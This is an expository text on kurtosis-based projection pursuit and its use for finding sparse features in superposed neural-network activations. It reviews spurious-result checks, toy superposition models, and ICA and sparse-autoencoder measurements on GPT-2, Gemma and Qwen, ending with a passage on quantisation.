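J. B. Copas asked in the 1986 discussion whether Jones and Sibson were "too dismissive of the problem of spurious results". Copas suspected that data with many variables would need an extremely large number of points, and compared the danger with that of choosing the best subset of variables in a regression, which can greatly exaggerate the coefficients of the chosen variables. Copas also wanted software to warn users when an apparently interesting feature could have arisen by chance.

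The paper had already mentioned the danger, citing a 1969 example by N. E. Day of apparent clusters in projections of Gaussian data. Jones and Sibson thought that treating an exploratory method like a significance test was misguided, but recommended comparing its scores with those from simulated data. A. W. Bowman and D. M. Titterington went further and proposed publishing tables of the highest scores that Gaussian data produce for various n and d. With a computer, an analyst can produce the relevant entry directly:

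1. Draw n standard Gaussian points in d dimensions.
2. Centre and whiten them in the same way as the real data.
3. Run the same search, with the same index and the same number of starting directions, and record the highest score.
4. Repeat this 99 times.

If the real data are Gaussian, there is a 1% chance that their highest projection score will exceed the highest scores from all 99 simulated Gaussian data sets. Whitening makes the original covariance irrelevant, so the simulated points can be drawn from a standard Gaussian. Each simulation has to repeat the whole search, since comparing the highest-scoring projection of the real data with random projections of noise would ignore the fact that it was selected for its score. Data with heavy tails in every direction will easily score higher than Gaussian noise, so a better comparison for them keeps the lengths of the whitened points and randomises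 their directions.

In their reply to Copas and the others, Jones and Sibson pointed out that this comparison with simulations works well only for the highest peak. A search usually finds several local maxima, and the second-highest peak in the real data has no obvious counterpart in the simulations. The search may also miss some peaks. Friedman compared every peak with the highest peak from each simulation, which Jones and Sibson called an obvious conservative approach. It reduces false discoveries but can dismiss a projection that shows weaker but real structure.

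Marriott thought the risk of chance structure was less important than the need for visible evidence, and proposed the principle that "if something cannot be seen, it is not there". This is a useful check on clustering programs that report groups nobody can see. But it doesn't protect against noise, because a search in many dimensions can produce visible but spurious clusters.

A more direct check is to search one half of the data for a direction and then project the held-out half onto it. The held-out half had no influence on the direction, so if the data are pure Gaussian noise, its projection is an ordinary Gaussian sample. With a million points in 2,304 dimensions, a typical pseudo-outlier gives an excess kurtosis of about 10.6 in the half used for the search. In the held-out half, the value should be zero with a standard error of about 0.007. An analyst who tests many directions on the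 same held-out half still has to allow for choosing the best of them.

Splitting the data halves n, which raises the spurious score in the search half from 5.3 to 10.6 and makes the search harder. Grozavescu and Girolami found that splitting reveals a failed search but does not help to find the right direction. To find it, the analyst needs more data, fewer dimensions to search, or an index less sensitive to single points.

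## Why mixtures of many sparse features look Gaussian

Neural networks produce data with thousands of dimensions, and researchers can collect almost as many data points as they want. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer of the model produces a list of d numbers for every token, called its activation vector. A million tokens give a cloud of a million points. If each vector is a sum of many small contributions, most projections of the cloud look nearly Gaussian. The summing can also make the individual contributions hard to find by searching for non-Gaussian directions.

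### Features and superposition

Many researchers assume that a network represents a feature, such as "this text is in French", by a direction in its activation space, and that an activation vector is roughly the sum of the directions of the features present. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill et al., 2025) illustrates this with a vision network, whose vector for a picture of an elephant and a pink ball is close to the sum of its vectors for separate pictures of each. The assumption does not cover every case, since *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026), a survey of the theory, cites evidence that some quantities vary along curves and that some concepts take up several dimensions.

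A d-dimensional space has at most d mutually perpendicular directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that small networks can represent more than d features by using directions that are not all perpendicular, which they called superposition. They trained networks to compress a list of feature values into fewer numbers and then rebuild the list. When a network compressed five features into two dimensions and the features were often active, it kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, it kept more of them, along directions that were not all perpendicular.

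Storing more features than dimensions causes interference, meaning that a reading along one feature's direction includes contributions from other features. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, which stores two on/off features in a single number, f₁ − f₂. A positive number means the first feature is active, and a negative number means the second is. This fails only when both are active and cancel out. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, reading the sign recovers about 99% of each feature's variance, while the best linear reading recovers only 50%.

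The survey's definition of superposition therefore requires that the directions overlap and that some decoder can recover the feature values to a stated accuracy. In one toy model that Shi and colleagues describe, sharing dimensions is optimal only for features with positive excess kurtosis. An on/off feature meets this condition if it is active on less than about 21% of inputs or more than about 79%.

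### A reading along a random direction

A simple model shows what projections of such data look like. Suppose a layer with d dimensions represents m features, and the direction wᵢ of each feature is a random draw from the unit sphere. The activation vector is

x = f₁w₁ + … + f_m w_m,

where each fᵢ is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the rest. On average, pm features are active at once. Real features differ in strength and frequency, and training does not place them at random, so the model is only a baseline.

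Projecting x onto a direction θ gives f₁a₁ + … + f_m a_m, where aᵢ = ⟨wᵢ, θ⟩. This is a weighted sum of independent variables, so the kurtosis formula for independent sources applies. For small p, the variance and the fourth cumulant of an on/off feature are both close to p, which gives

excess kurtosis = Σaᵢ⁴ / (p(Σaᵢ²)²).

For a random θ, aᵢ² averages 1/d and aᵢ⁴ averages about 3/d². The two sums are then about m/d and 3m/d², and the excess kurtosis is about

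(3m/d²) / (p·m²/d²) = 3/(pm).

The number of dimensions cancels out, so the excess kurtosis depends only on the average number of active features, not on the total number the layer represents. With an average of 3 active features the excess kurtosis is 1, with 50 it is 0.06, and with 300 it is 0.01.

Even the 0.06 comes from variation in the vectors' lengths, as in Dümbgen and Zerial's example of rare non-zero coordinates, and has little to do with individual features. The lengths vary because some inputs have more active features than others.

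### A reading along a feature's own direction

Now let θ be w₁, the direction of the first feature. Its own weight a₁ is 1, and the other weights are as small as before. The sums become 1 + m/d and 1 + 3m/d², so

excess kurtosis = (1 + 3m/d²) / (p(1 + m/d)²).

The table gives both values for 1,000 dimensions, with p chosen so that 50 features are active on average.

| Features, m | Inputs on which a given feature is active | Random direction | Feature's own direction |
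|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 200 | 0.06 | 1.7 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| 333,000 | 1 in 6,700 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

The sparser a feature is, the more its distribution departs from a Gaussian, but interference makes this harder to detect. Without interference, an on/off feature has an excess kurtosis of about 1/p, which is 200 in the first row and 20,000 in the last. Interference reduces the feature's share of the variance to 1/(1 + m/d), which is 1/11 in the first row and about 1/1,000 in the last. The feature's contribution to the kurtosis is proportional to the square of that share.

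The interference on a single input is equally strong in every row of the table. About 50 other features are active, and each adds or subtracts roughly 0.03, so the interference has a standard deviation of √(50/1,000), or 0.22. When the feature itself is active, it adds 1, which is about 4.5 standard deviations. The rows differ in how often the feature is active. If it is active on one input in 200, the histogram has a visible heavy tail, but if it is active on one in 20,000, it hardly affects the fourth moment.

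Making a feature rarer therefore raises the excess kurtosis along its direction only up to a point. With the first row's background interference held fixed, the excess kurtosis is almost zero if the feature is active on 21% of inputs, about 3.9 at 3%, and 0.25 at 0.05%. Strength matters more. Among a million features, doubling one feature's strength from 1 to 2 raises the excess kurtosis along its direction from 0.08 to 0.38.

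### The limit at d²/3

When m is much larger than d, the formula for a feature's own direction splits into two terms,

d²/(pm²) + 3/(pm).

The first term comes from the feature, and the second is the background that every direction shares. They are equal when the number of features, m, is d²/3, where d is the number of dimensions. Below this threshold, a feature's own direction has more than twice the excess kurtosis of a typical direction, but the difference soon becomes small above it. The threshold is about 333,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, 197,000 in 768 and 1.8 million in 2,304.

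The figure comes from this simple model, not from a published theorem, and the crossover it marks is gradual. With a million features in 1,000 dimensions, excess kurtosis differs by only about 0.0001 between typical directions, so exact averages would still distinguish an excess kurtosis of 0.08 from one of 0.06. Dividing every vector by its length would also remove most of the background, because it comes from the varying lengths.

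In practice, the amount of data sets a stricter limit, because a pseudo-outlier in a sample of n points has an excess kurtosis of about d²/n. A feature's own contribution, d²/(pm²), exceeds this only if n is greater than pm². Multiplying both sides by p gives

pn > (pm)².

The left side is the number of data points on which the feature is active, and the right side is the square of the number of features active at once. With 50 features active at once, a feature has to be active on about 2,500 data points before its direction scores higher than a pseudo-outlier. This takes about 500,000 data points if there are 10,000 features in total, and about 50 million if there are a million.

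On/off features are lopsided as well as heavy-tailed, so the third cumulant can also detect them. With 10,000 features, the third cumulant (after scaling the projection to variance 1) is 0.39 along a feature's direction and within about 0.01 of zero along most others. In a sample of a million points, a pseudo-outlier has an excess kurtosis of about 1, close to the feature's 1.7, but a third cumulant of only about 0.03. The third cumulant may therefore be better than kurtosis for finding on/off features.

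### Published results on more sources than dimensions

The model is a case of independent component analysis with more sources than dimensions. *On the Optimization Landscape of Tensor Decompositions* (Ge and Ma, 2017) studies almost the same fourth-power score for m random directions. On its scale, a random direction scores 3m on average and a true direction scores about d² more, so the crossover is again at m = d²/3.

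Ge and Ma's theorem concerns hill-climbing when m is well above d but well below d². Among directions that score even slightly more than 3m, the only local maxima are 2m directions, each close to a true direction or its negative. A search that starts from a slightly better direction than a random one will therefore reach a feature. Ge and Ma conjectured, but did not prove, that a few steps from a random start are enough to reach such a direction. The theorem also assumes exact fourth moments, so it does not address pseudo-outliers.

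The full distribution determines far more than its fourth moments do. According to *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, it determines the directions of any number of non-Gaussian sources, provided no two directions lie on the same line. If one source is Gaussian, random directions remain identifiable for up to d(d − 1)/2 sources, or 499,500 in 1,000 dimensions. This limit happens to be close to d²/3, but it applies to a different problem, in which the distribution is known perfectly.

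The condition about lines matters for neural networks because Elhage and colleagues' networks often placed two features in exactly opposite directions. ICA treats such a pair as a single source that takes the values −1, 0 and 1.

*Fourier PCA and Robust Tensor Decomposition* (Goyal, Vempala and Xiao, 2013) gave the first algorithm proved to recover the mixing weights in polynomial time when sources outnumber dimensions. The method can use higher-order cumulants, so the number of sources can be arbitrarily large compared with the dimension. With a million features in 1,000 dimensions, the sixth cumulant is about 0.4 along a feature's direction and 0.006 along a typical one, a much clearer difference than the fourth cumulant's 0.08 against 0.06. But the sixth cumulant requires more data. A pseudo-outlier contributes d³/n to it, and reducing this contribution below 0.4 takes more than 2.5 billion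 points.

Identifiable directions can be very hard to estimate, even in two dimensions. In *Identifiable but Hard to Estimate*, Xiao, Fang and colleagues (2026) mixed ten independent sources into a plane, along directions spaced 18 degrees apart. Each source has an excess kurtosis of 4, and every one-dimensional projection of the mixture has an excess kurtosis of exactly 0.6. The fourth moments therefore show that the data are not Gaussian but contain no information about where the ten directions lie.

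Xiao and colleagues assumed that the analyst knows everything except the rotation of the whole set. Even then, finding the rotation to within 4.5 degrees, with a success rate of at least 75% whatever the true rotation, takes about 60 million observations. The problem is this hard because the equal spacing cancels the information in the lower moments. Random directions would not cancel it as completely, so the example shows how hard the problem can be but isn't an estimate for real networks.

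### Writing and reading directions

The direction that a feature adds to the activation vector, its writing direction, is often not the best direction for reading the feature. Suppose two features in a plane have writing directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Projecting onto (1, 0) gives f₁ + 0.6f₂, which mixes the two. Projecting onto (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to the second writing direction, gives 0.8f₁. If the features are independent and equally common, the excess kurtosis along the first feature's writing direction is only 61% of that along its reading direction, so a search for high kurtosis ranks the reading direction higher.

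In general, the best linear reading of feature i uses the direction S⁻¹wᵢ, where S is the covariance matrix of the activations. This is the same as whitening the data and projecting onto the whitened wᵢ, so a search in whitened data is a search for reading directions. When Liu and Han (2026) apply ICA to language models in *ICA Lens*, they use a "reading map" to measure how strongly each component is active on a token, and a separate "writing map", its pseudo-inverse, to change the activations.

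Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, also define separate feature vectors and read-off vectors, and note that nearly perpendicular feature vectors can serve as their own read-offs. This roughly holds in the random model. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, switching from the writing direction to the best reading direction raises the feature's share of the variance from 1/11 to 1/10, and the projection's excess kurtosis from 1.7 to about 2. With 2,000 features, the share rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

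No choice of linear readings removes all the interference. Linear readings of m independent features of equal variance in d dimensions recover at most d/m of the features' variance on average, according to a bound from Shi and colleagues. With ten times as many features as dimensions, even the best linear readings are at least 90% interference on average.

### Gaussian-looking neurons

A neuron's value is one coordinate of the activation vector, so its histogram shows the activations projected onto a coordinate axis. If the axes have no special relation to the features, the neuron's values are distributed like a projection onto a random direction. In the example with 50 active features, their excess kurtosis is 0.06, and you can't tell from the histogram that the features are sparse.

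Gaussian-looking neurons are little evidence of hidden sparse features, because many hypotheses besides superposition also predict them. For example, a layer whose activations are pure Gaussian noise, with no sparse features, has an excess kurtosis of 0 in every direction. With 10,000 tokens, the sampling error is about 0.05, which is too large to distinguish this layer from one that mixes many sparse features. More data would reveal the mixture's slightly heavy tails, but any variation in the lengths of the activation vectors also produces heavy tails.

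Neurons can look Gaussian without superposition. Suppose a layer has 1,000 dimensions and 1,000 features on perpendicular directions, each active on 5% of inputs. If the feature directions are a random rotation of the axes, a typical neuron has an excess kurtosis of about 0.045, while the projection onto each feature's own direction has about 15. Every neuron responds to many features, but ICA could still recover them all.

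Some neurons are non-Gaussian simply because of their activation function. Many networks use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so a Gaussian variable that passes through it has half its values at exactly zero, whatever the variable represents. Elhage and colleagues point out that such functions can also encourage features to line up with individual neurons. Random directions are therefore a safer baseline than neurons in those layers.

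### Frequent features and groups of features

Liu and Han search for non-Gaussian directions because they expect interpretable directions to respond to a small set of contexts. The model supports this for features that are sparse, strong and not too numerous. But a network may also use features that are active much of the time.

Some evidence for frequent features comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that learn to rebuild activation vectors from a few directions in a large set. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes several frequent features that recurred across autoencoders for the language model GPT-2 Small. One was active on about 40% of tokens and was stronger later in the text. Another was active on about 35% and was stronger earlier in the text. A third responded to repetition and was active on about 20%.

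Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether such directions are artefacts of training. When they removed the subspace that these directions span and trained new autoencoders, few new frequent directions appeared. This suggests that the directions belong to the language model's activations. Sun and colleagues identified several roles for them, including tracking a token's position and marking parts of speech.

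A low non-Gaussianity score is poor evidence that a direction is meaningless. A kurtosis search would miss an on/off feature that is active on 21% of inputs, although a search on the third cumulant could still find it. If a feature's values are Gaussian and independent of everything else, no search based on distance from a Gaussian can find it.

High scores are also ambiguous, because a non-Gaussian direction can come from a group of features that occur together. In the example with a million features, if ten are always active together, their directions add up to a vector of length about 3.2. The excess kurtosis along that vector is about 2, compared with about 0.08 along each member's own direction. The search finds the group's direction and misses those of its members, which are each about 72 degrees away. Nothing in the data distinguishes ten features that never occur apart from one strong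 feature. If the ten sometimes occur apart, the non-Gaussian direction represents only what they have in common.

Training can strengthen such groups. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress lists showing which of 10,000 common words occur in passages from Wikipedia. When the networks had few dimensions, or when training penalised large weights, they gave similar directions to words that tend to occur together. The months of the year formed a circle, and "December" helped reconstruct "Christmas". Interference between such words is useful because the presence of one is evidence for the other. The directions in these networks are far from random, so the limit of d²/3 need not hold.

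The angle between two directions also doesn't fully measure interference. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) defines effective interference, which for on/off features equals the cosine of the angle times the probability that both are active. Two features that never occur together have zero effective interference, however close their directions are.

### Reading many features at once

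A histogram of one projection doesn't show which other features are active on the same input, and that information matters when reading the features. In the example with 50 active features, suppose we count a feature as active whenever the reading along its direction exceeds 0.5. Interference alone pushes about 1.3% of the inactive features over this threshold. This gives about 130 false detections per input with 10,000 features and nearly 13,000 with a million, alongside the 50 features that are really active.

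Adding dimensions makes linear readings of the features more accurate. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, analyses m features in random directions, k of them active, and shows that about k log m dimensions are enough for accurate linear readings on a typical input. With 50 active features and no noise, the paper's formula guarantees with 99% probability that every reading is within 0.5 of the true value, given about 5,800 dimensions for 10,000 features or 7,600 for a million. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) sets the stricter requirement that one linear map must work for every possible set of k active features, so the number of dimensions has to grow almost as fast as k².

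Sparse coding does better by choosing all the active features together, looking for a small set of directions whose weighted sum reproduces the whole activation vector. One method picks the direction with the strongest reading, fits the vector with a weighted sum of the directions chosen so far, subtracts that sum and repeats the process on the remainder. Each correct choice removes a source of interference from all the remaining readings. Removing 25 of the 50 active features lowers the standard deviation of the interference from 0.22 to 0.16. Under suitable conditions on the directions, sparse methods recover every set of k features exactly with about k log(m/k) dimensions, ignoring constants.

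No method can tell apart two sets of features that produce the same vector. Shi and colleagues give the example of three feature directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Any one feature is easy to recognise when active alone, but if all three are active with equal strength, they add up to zero, which is also the vector produced when none are active.

Sparse coding also requires the feature directions, which nobody knows in advance for a real network. A sparse autoencoder has to learn them from the activations, and it can reconstruct the activations well without finding the right ones. Shi and colleagues cite an analysis in which the best possible autoencoder recovered the true features only when they were extremely sparse. ICA instead looks for directions along which the activations are non-Gaussian, but it returns at most d of them, however many features the network represents.

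## Measurements on language models

Liu and Han ran ICA on three language models (GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base) to see whether activations along interpretable directions have a distinctively shaped distribution. For each layer, they recorded one million activation vectors from the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. They measured excess kurtosis along the ICA directions, along the directions of publicly released SAEs, and along 32,768 random directions per layer. In all three models, the random projections were close to Gaussian, the SAE projections less so, and the ICA projections were the least Gaussian.

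Liu and Han list the excess kurtosis of 150 randomly drawn ICA components, 50 from each model. The median is 24 for GPT-2's layers, 17 for Gemma's and 21 for Qwen's, compared with 3 for a Laplace distribution. The highest value, 298, is for a GPT-2 component that responds to the word "after".

### Extreme vectors and slow convergence

In many language models, the vectors for a few tokens contain massive activations, values so large that these vectors are far longer than the others. They can make the projections onto every direction heavy-tailed, so Liu and Han divide each vector by its length before centring and whitening.

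This also helped FastICA, which often fails to converge on raw activations. Under its usual rule, a layer passes only when every component has stopped changing between updates, so a few slow components can make the whole layer fail. Liu and Han added a fallback rule that passes a layer once 95% of its components have settled and marks the rest as unstable. The table shows how many of GPT-2's 12 layers passed with a million vectors each.

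| Rule | Raw vectors | Vectors of equal length |
|---|---|---|
| Every component has settled | 2 | 8 |
| 95% of components have settled | 6 | 10 |

If a layer fails both rules, the program halves the number of components and tries again.

Convergence alone is poor evidence that the directions are real. With only 1,000 vectors per layer, FastICA still converged on nine of GPT-2's layers under the strict rule, one more than with a million. GPT-2's vectors have 768 dimensions, and with so few points per dimension, even Gaussian noise has clearly non-Gaussian projections.

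### Comparison with noise

The ICA scores have to be compared with those a search could find in Gaussian noise, where a pseudo-outlier has an excess kurtosis of about d²/n.

| Model | Dimensions, d | d²/n for a million vectors | Median of the listed components |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 0.6 | 24 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 2,048 | 4.2 | 21 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 5.3 | 17 |

In GPT-2, 49 of the 50 listed components score above 0.9, the value for the farthest of a million Gaussian points. The other component has an excess kurtosis of −1.1, which is also too far from zero to be noise. A component that encodes a token's position in the text could have a similar excess kurtosis, since evenly spread positions give −1.2, but the annotators found no label for this one.

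Of Gemma's 47 listed layer components, 12 fall below the corresponding value of 7, which would make its results less secure if the fits had used all the dimensions. But the component numbers never exceed 890, which suggests that most of these fits used half the dimensions or fewer. With 1,152 dimensions, the farthest point gives only about 1.9, and 44 of the 47 components score higher. FastICA also used the log-cosh index here, which a single point hardly affects.

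However, Gaussian noise is too lenient a comparison if the vectors have unequal lengths after whitening. Liu and Han equalise the lengths before whitening, but whitening can make them unequal again. A point at distance r from the centre of the whitened cloud contributes about r⁴/n to the excess kurtosis in its own direction. In GPT-2, a single token at a distance of 70, about 2.5 times the typical 28, would be enough to reach the median of 24. A simulation that kept the whitened lengths and randomised the directions would show how often unequal lengths alone produce kurtosis this high.

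There is indirect evidence that most components are not pseudo-outliers of this kind. For a typical component, about 20 tokens score at least half as high as the top token, whereas a pseudo-outlier would usually have only one such token.

The evidence is weaker for the token embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent vocabulary items before the first layer. Liu and Han fitted these separately. Gemma has only one vector for each of its 256,000 items, so d²/n is about 21. One of its embedding components has an excess kurtosis of 13, below that ratio, yet the annotators confidently labelled it "kick". Each point in an embedding is a single word, so even a pseudo-outlier would be easy to label. A second annotator's revised label covers both "Kick" and "kicks", which suggests a small group of related words, but the kurtosis doesn't show that this group is special.

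### Why the SAE result is more telling

SAE training doesn't reward kurtosis directly, yet the SAE directions were less Gaussian than random ones. The public SAEs for Gemma were each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens, so the million tokens in this measurement could hardly have influenced them. Chance patterns in the sample therefore can't explain their kurtosis. This argument doesn't apply to the ICA directions, because Liu and Han fitted them to a million tokens from the same text collection used for the measurement.

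The SAE result is still not a fully independent confirmation, because SAE training favours directions that are strongly active on a few inputs, and such directions usually have heavy tails. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) cites a result that turns the search for sparse dictionaries into a search for directions with large fourth powers, which is close to a search for high kurtosis. Even so, an SAE would find no heavy-tailed directions if the activations were Gaussian. The SAE result therefore shows that the activations contain heavy-tailed directions, but not that every sparse direction is a feature of the network.

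The gap in kurtosis between ICA and SAE directions is harder to interpret because Liu and Han projected the activations onto the ICA reading directions but onto the SAE writing directions. Writing directions can have lower kurtosis, so this mismatch may explain some of the gap.

The random baseline has a similar weakness. Liu and Han drew the random directions in unwhitened data, where the axes of largest variance contribute most to every projection. A baseline that matches ICA would use random directions in the whitened data. If the whitened vectors differ widely in length, projections onto those directions would have heavier tails.

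### The human audit

Liu and Han asked expert annotators to label the 150 components in the random sample, to find out whether people could interpret them. For each component, an annotator looked at the text where it scored highest, proposed a label, and wrote new prompts to test that label. The annotators labelled 127 components with high confidence, 8 with medium confidence and 7 with low confidence, and found no reliable label for the other 8.

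The tests were fairly strict. The component for "after" scored −22.4 on a sentence about playing outside after homework, and −1.0 on the same sentence with "when" in place of "after" (the sign of an ICA component is arbitrary). A component for video-game language scored 21.5 on a sentence about game tactics and 0.2 on a sentence about dinner with the same structure. A second expert wrote further prompts for the 127 confident labels and judged 121 of them fully supported and the other six partly supported.

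Liu and Han did not label random directions under the same protocol, so the audit can't show how much more interpretable ICA directions are than random ones. A stricter control would use the whitened vectors of individual tokens as directions. Such a direction would probably respond to the same word in similar contexts and could pass many of the prompt tests, even if ICA had never selected it.

The listed kurtosis values partly substitute for this missing control. ICA has to return as many directions as requested, including some that are nearly Gaussian. The following counts group the 150 components by excess kurtosis.

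| Excess kurtosis | High confidence | Medium | Low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 or less | 1 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| More than 1.2 | 126 | 8 | 4 | 2 |

Only one of the ten least heavy-tailed components received a confident label, compared with 90% of the rest. This is good evidence that kurtosis and interpretability are correlated in these models, though ten components is a small sample. The annotators were also not blind to kurtosis, since their program displayed it for each component.

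Some components with high kurtosis were hard to label. One, with an excess kurtosis of 75, responded to apostrophes in a pattern that the annotators couldn't work out. Another, at 184, received only a low-confidence label as a memorised string in a piece of code.

### Kurtosis and context

Liu and Han also measured how much text a component depends on. They took the tokens where it scored highest and kept only the token itself, then the token and the one before it, and so on up to eleven tokens. The effective receptive field is the average number of tokens at which the component first regains its original sign and ranks among the 15 strongest.

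Components with higher kurtosis tended to need less context, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. The GPT-2 component for "any" has an excess kurtosis of 194 and needs only one token. A Gemma component for information about British public life has an excess kurtosis of 6.8 and needs 7.7 tokens on average. Some components are exceptions, such as a Gemma component for citation markers that has an excess kurtosis of 94 but needs 7.5 tokens.

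The sparse-feature calculation suggests a reason for this. A single word is rare, so a component that responds only to that word has a heavy tail. A topic can stay active over a whole passage, so it is less sparse across tokens. In one example, a GPT-2 component rises at "bank" and remains active at "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash", but stays near zero throughout a sentence about a library.

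Some of the correlation may come from how Liu and Han measure context. All components have the same variance, so those with high kurtosis tend to have very high top scores. Such a component can lose half its score when the context is cut and still rank among the 15 strongest, while one with a lower top score may drop out. The correlation would be more convincing if each component had to regain a fixed share of its own score.

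Even so, a search that ranks directions by kurtosis is likely to find detectors for single words before directions that track topics or arguments. Word detectors may reveal little about what a model computes, because they may only repeat information already in the input.

### Overlap, probing and intervention

ICA and SAEs find partly the same directions. Liu and Han matched each ICA component to the SAE direction at the smallest angle to it. In the audited sample, the median cosine was 0.44 for GPT-2, 0.43 for Gemma and 0.42 for Qwen. Chance can't explain these values, because among 30,000 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest to a given direction would have a cosine of only about 0.15. But a cosine of 0.44 corresponds to an angle of 64 degrees, so most components have no close SAE counterpart.

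The closest pairs, with cosines of about 0.7, also tended to respond to the same tokens. One such pair showed that existing labels can be unreliable. A public website labelled a Gemma SAE feature as encouragement, but its nearest ICA component suggested a narrative about a woman. In tests, the SAE feature scored 99.5 on a sentence about a woman's passions and 77.0 when the subject was male.

Liu and Han then used SAEBench, a set of tests designed for SAEs. One test selects the few features that best distinguish a topic, such as world news, and trains a simple classifier on them. Across eight data sets, ICA was competitive with the public SAEs and did better than PCA. ICA's non-Gaussian directions therefore concentrated the relevant information better than PCA's high-variance directions.

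A second test sets selected features to zero and measures the effect on classifiers for several topics. Removing a good set of features should affect the target classifier much more than the others. ICA did better than the SAEs when the test removed a small or moderate number of features, but the SAEs matched or beat ICA when it removed more. Liu and Han warn against relying on this test alone, citing a 2026 audit by David Chanin that found it sensitive to its settings.

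Both tests measure what a classifier can extract from the activations, so neither shows whether the language model uses the direction. ICA also returns too few components to replace an SAE with tens of thousands of features. Liu and Han recommend ICA as a first look that takes little compute.

### An earlier ICA baseline

In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues compared ICA with random directions using an automated score. GPT-4 wrote a description of a direction from text that strongly activated it, and a second model used the description to predict activations on other text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. In the small language model Pythia-70M, SAE features scored highest on average. ICA came second, ahead of random directions, coordinate axes and PCA, and was about as good as the SAE in one layer.

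Having less data may have put ICA at a disadvantage, but this is unlikely to explain much of the difference. ICA ran on about 4 million vectors, and one of the researchers commented under the forum post *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models* that the autoencoders had seen 10 to 50 times more data. The vectors had 512 dimensions, so d²/n was only about 0.07 for ICA. The limit on the number of components and the convergence problems that Liu and Han later addressed are more plausible explanations.

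Cunningham and colleagues also found that directions with higher kurtosis received higher interpretability scores. They gave the central limit theorem as a reason, since interference from many other features should be roughly Gaussian. The correlation was weak (0.24 in their text, 0.15 in their table), so kurtosis accounted for at most 6% of the variation in scores. A word detector can usually be explained from short pieces of text, so the link between kurtosis and context could produce such a correlation even if heavy-tailed directions were no more important to the model.

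### Networks that have learned nothing

A network with random weights is a stronger control than random directions in a trained one. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. The automated interpretability scores for the trained and random versions were very similar in the largest model and differed more in small models.

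Another control kept the trained weights but gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred. The scores fell almost to chance. This suggests that much of what the SAEs found in the random networks came from the text, in which each word occurs rarely and always enters the network as the same vector.

The mathematics of ICA supports the same conclusion. If activations x are a mixture of independent sources, then Wx also mixes the same sources for any invertible matrix W. Whitening removes W apart from a rotation, so ICA recovers the same sources from Wx as from x. An invertible random linear layer therefore preserves every non-Gaussian source in its input. Real layers are not linear, but Heap and colleagues found in toy experiments that small random networks can preserve sparse structure and may increase it.

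In the trained models, SAE features in deeper layers did respond to a wider variety of tokens, while in the random models they stayed tied to one or a few. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that high average scores are insufficient evidence of learned features, not that SAEs fail to find them.

The ICA components with the highest kurtosis are therefore the least convincing evidence of learning, since they tend to be word detectors, which a random network could also contain. Components that depend on earlier text are better evidence. They become more common in the deeper layers of Liu and Han's three models, and those that depend on the most context are often most common in the middle layers. Running the same ICA program on randomised copies of these models would show how much training adds to the kurtosis.

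Nearly random directions can also score well in trained networks. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Shi and colleagues constrained SAEs so that their directions barely moved from their random starting points. They report that these SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests.

### Kurtosis across the coordinates of one vector

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, used kurtosis to test whether the coordinate axes of the residual stream are special. Large models have outlier coordinates whose values can be 20 times larger than any others, although in principle the axes should not be special. Every layer reads from and writes to the stream through a matrix, so rotating the stream and changing the matrices to match gives a network that computes exactly the same function.

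The test treats the coordinates of one token's activation vector as a sample and calculates their kurtosis, without subtracting 3. ICA instead calculates kurtosis across many tokens' projections onto one direction. If the axes have no special relation to the activation vector, its coordinates behave like projections of a fixed point onto random directions, so their kurtosis should be close to 3.

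In a model with 200 million parameters, the average kurtosis was far above 3, and a typical layer had 20 to 60 outlier coordinates out of 1,280. This high kurtosis shows that the original axes are not typical directions. After a random rotation, the kurtosis was almost exactly 3, but this gives no information about the features because the same would happen with any fixed vector.

To find the cause, Elhage and colleagues changed the normalisation step to treat all directions alike, but the outliers remained. They also trained a model in which every layer used its own random rotation of the residual stream. This model performed as well as the original, and its residual stream had a kurtosis close to 3. The outlier axes are therefore unnecessary for performance and appear to be a side effect of training.

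They suspected the optimiser Adam, which scales each parameter's update separately and so treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* reproduced the outliers in a model with 12 million parameters and attributed them to Adam. Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2024) found that Adam trains transformers less well after a random rotation of the parameter space, which confirms that Adam's performance depends on the choice of axes.

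A direction can be statistically exceptional without representing anything in particular. The coordinate axes of the residual stream are exceptional, but Cunningham and colleagues found them no more interpretable than random directions.

### Random rotations in quantisation

Engineers use the near-Gaussianity of random projections to make language models smaller and faster. Quantisation stores each number in a few bits, for example by rounding it to one of 16 levels. One very large coordinate forces the levels far apart, so the small coordinates lose most of their detail. A random rotation spreads the large value over all the coordinates.

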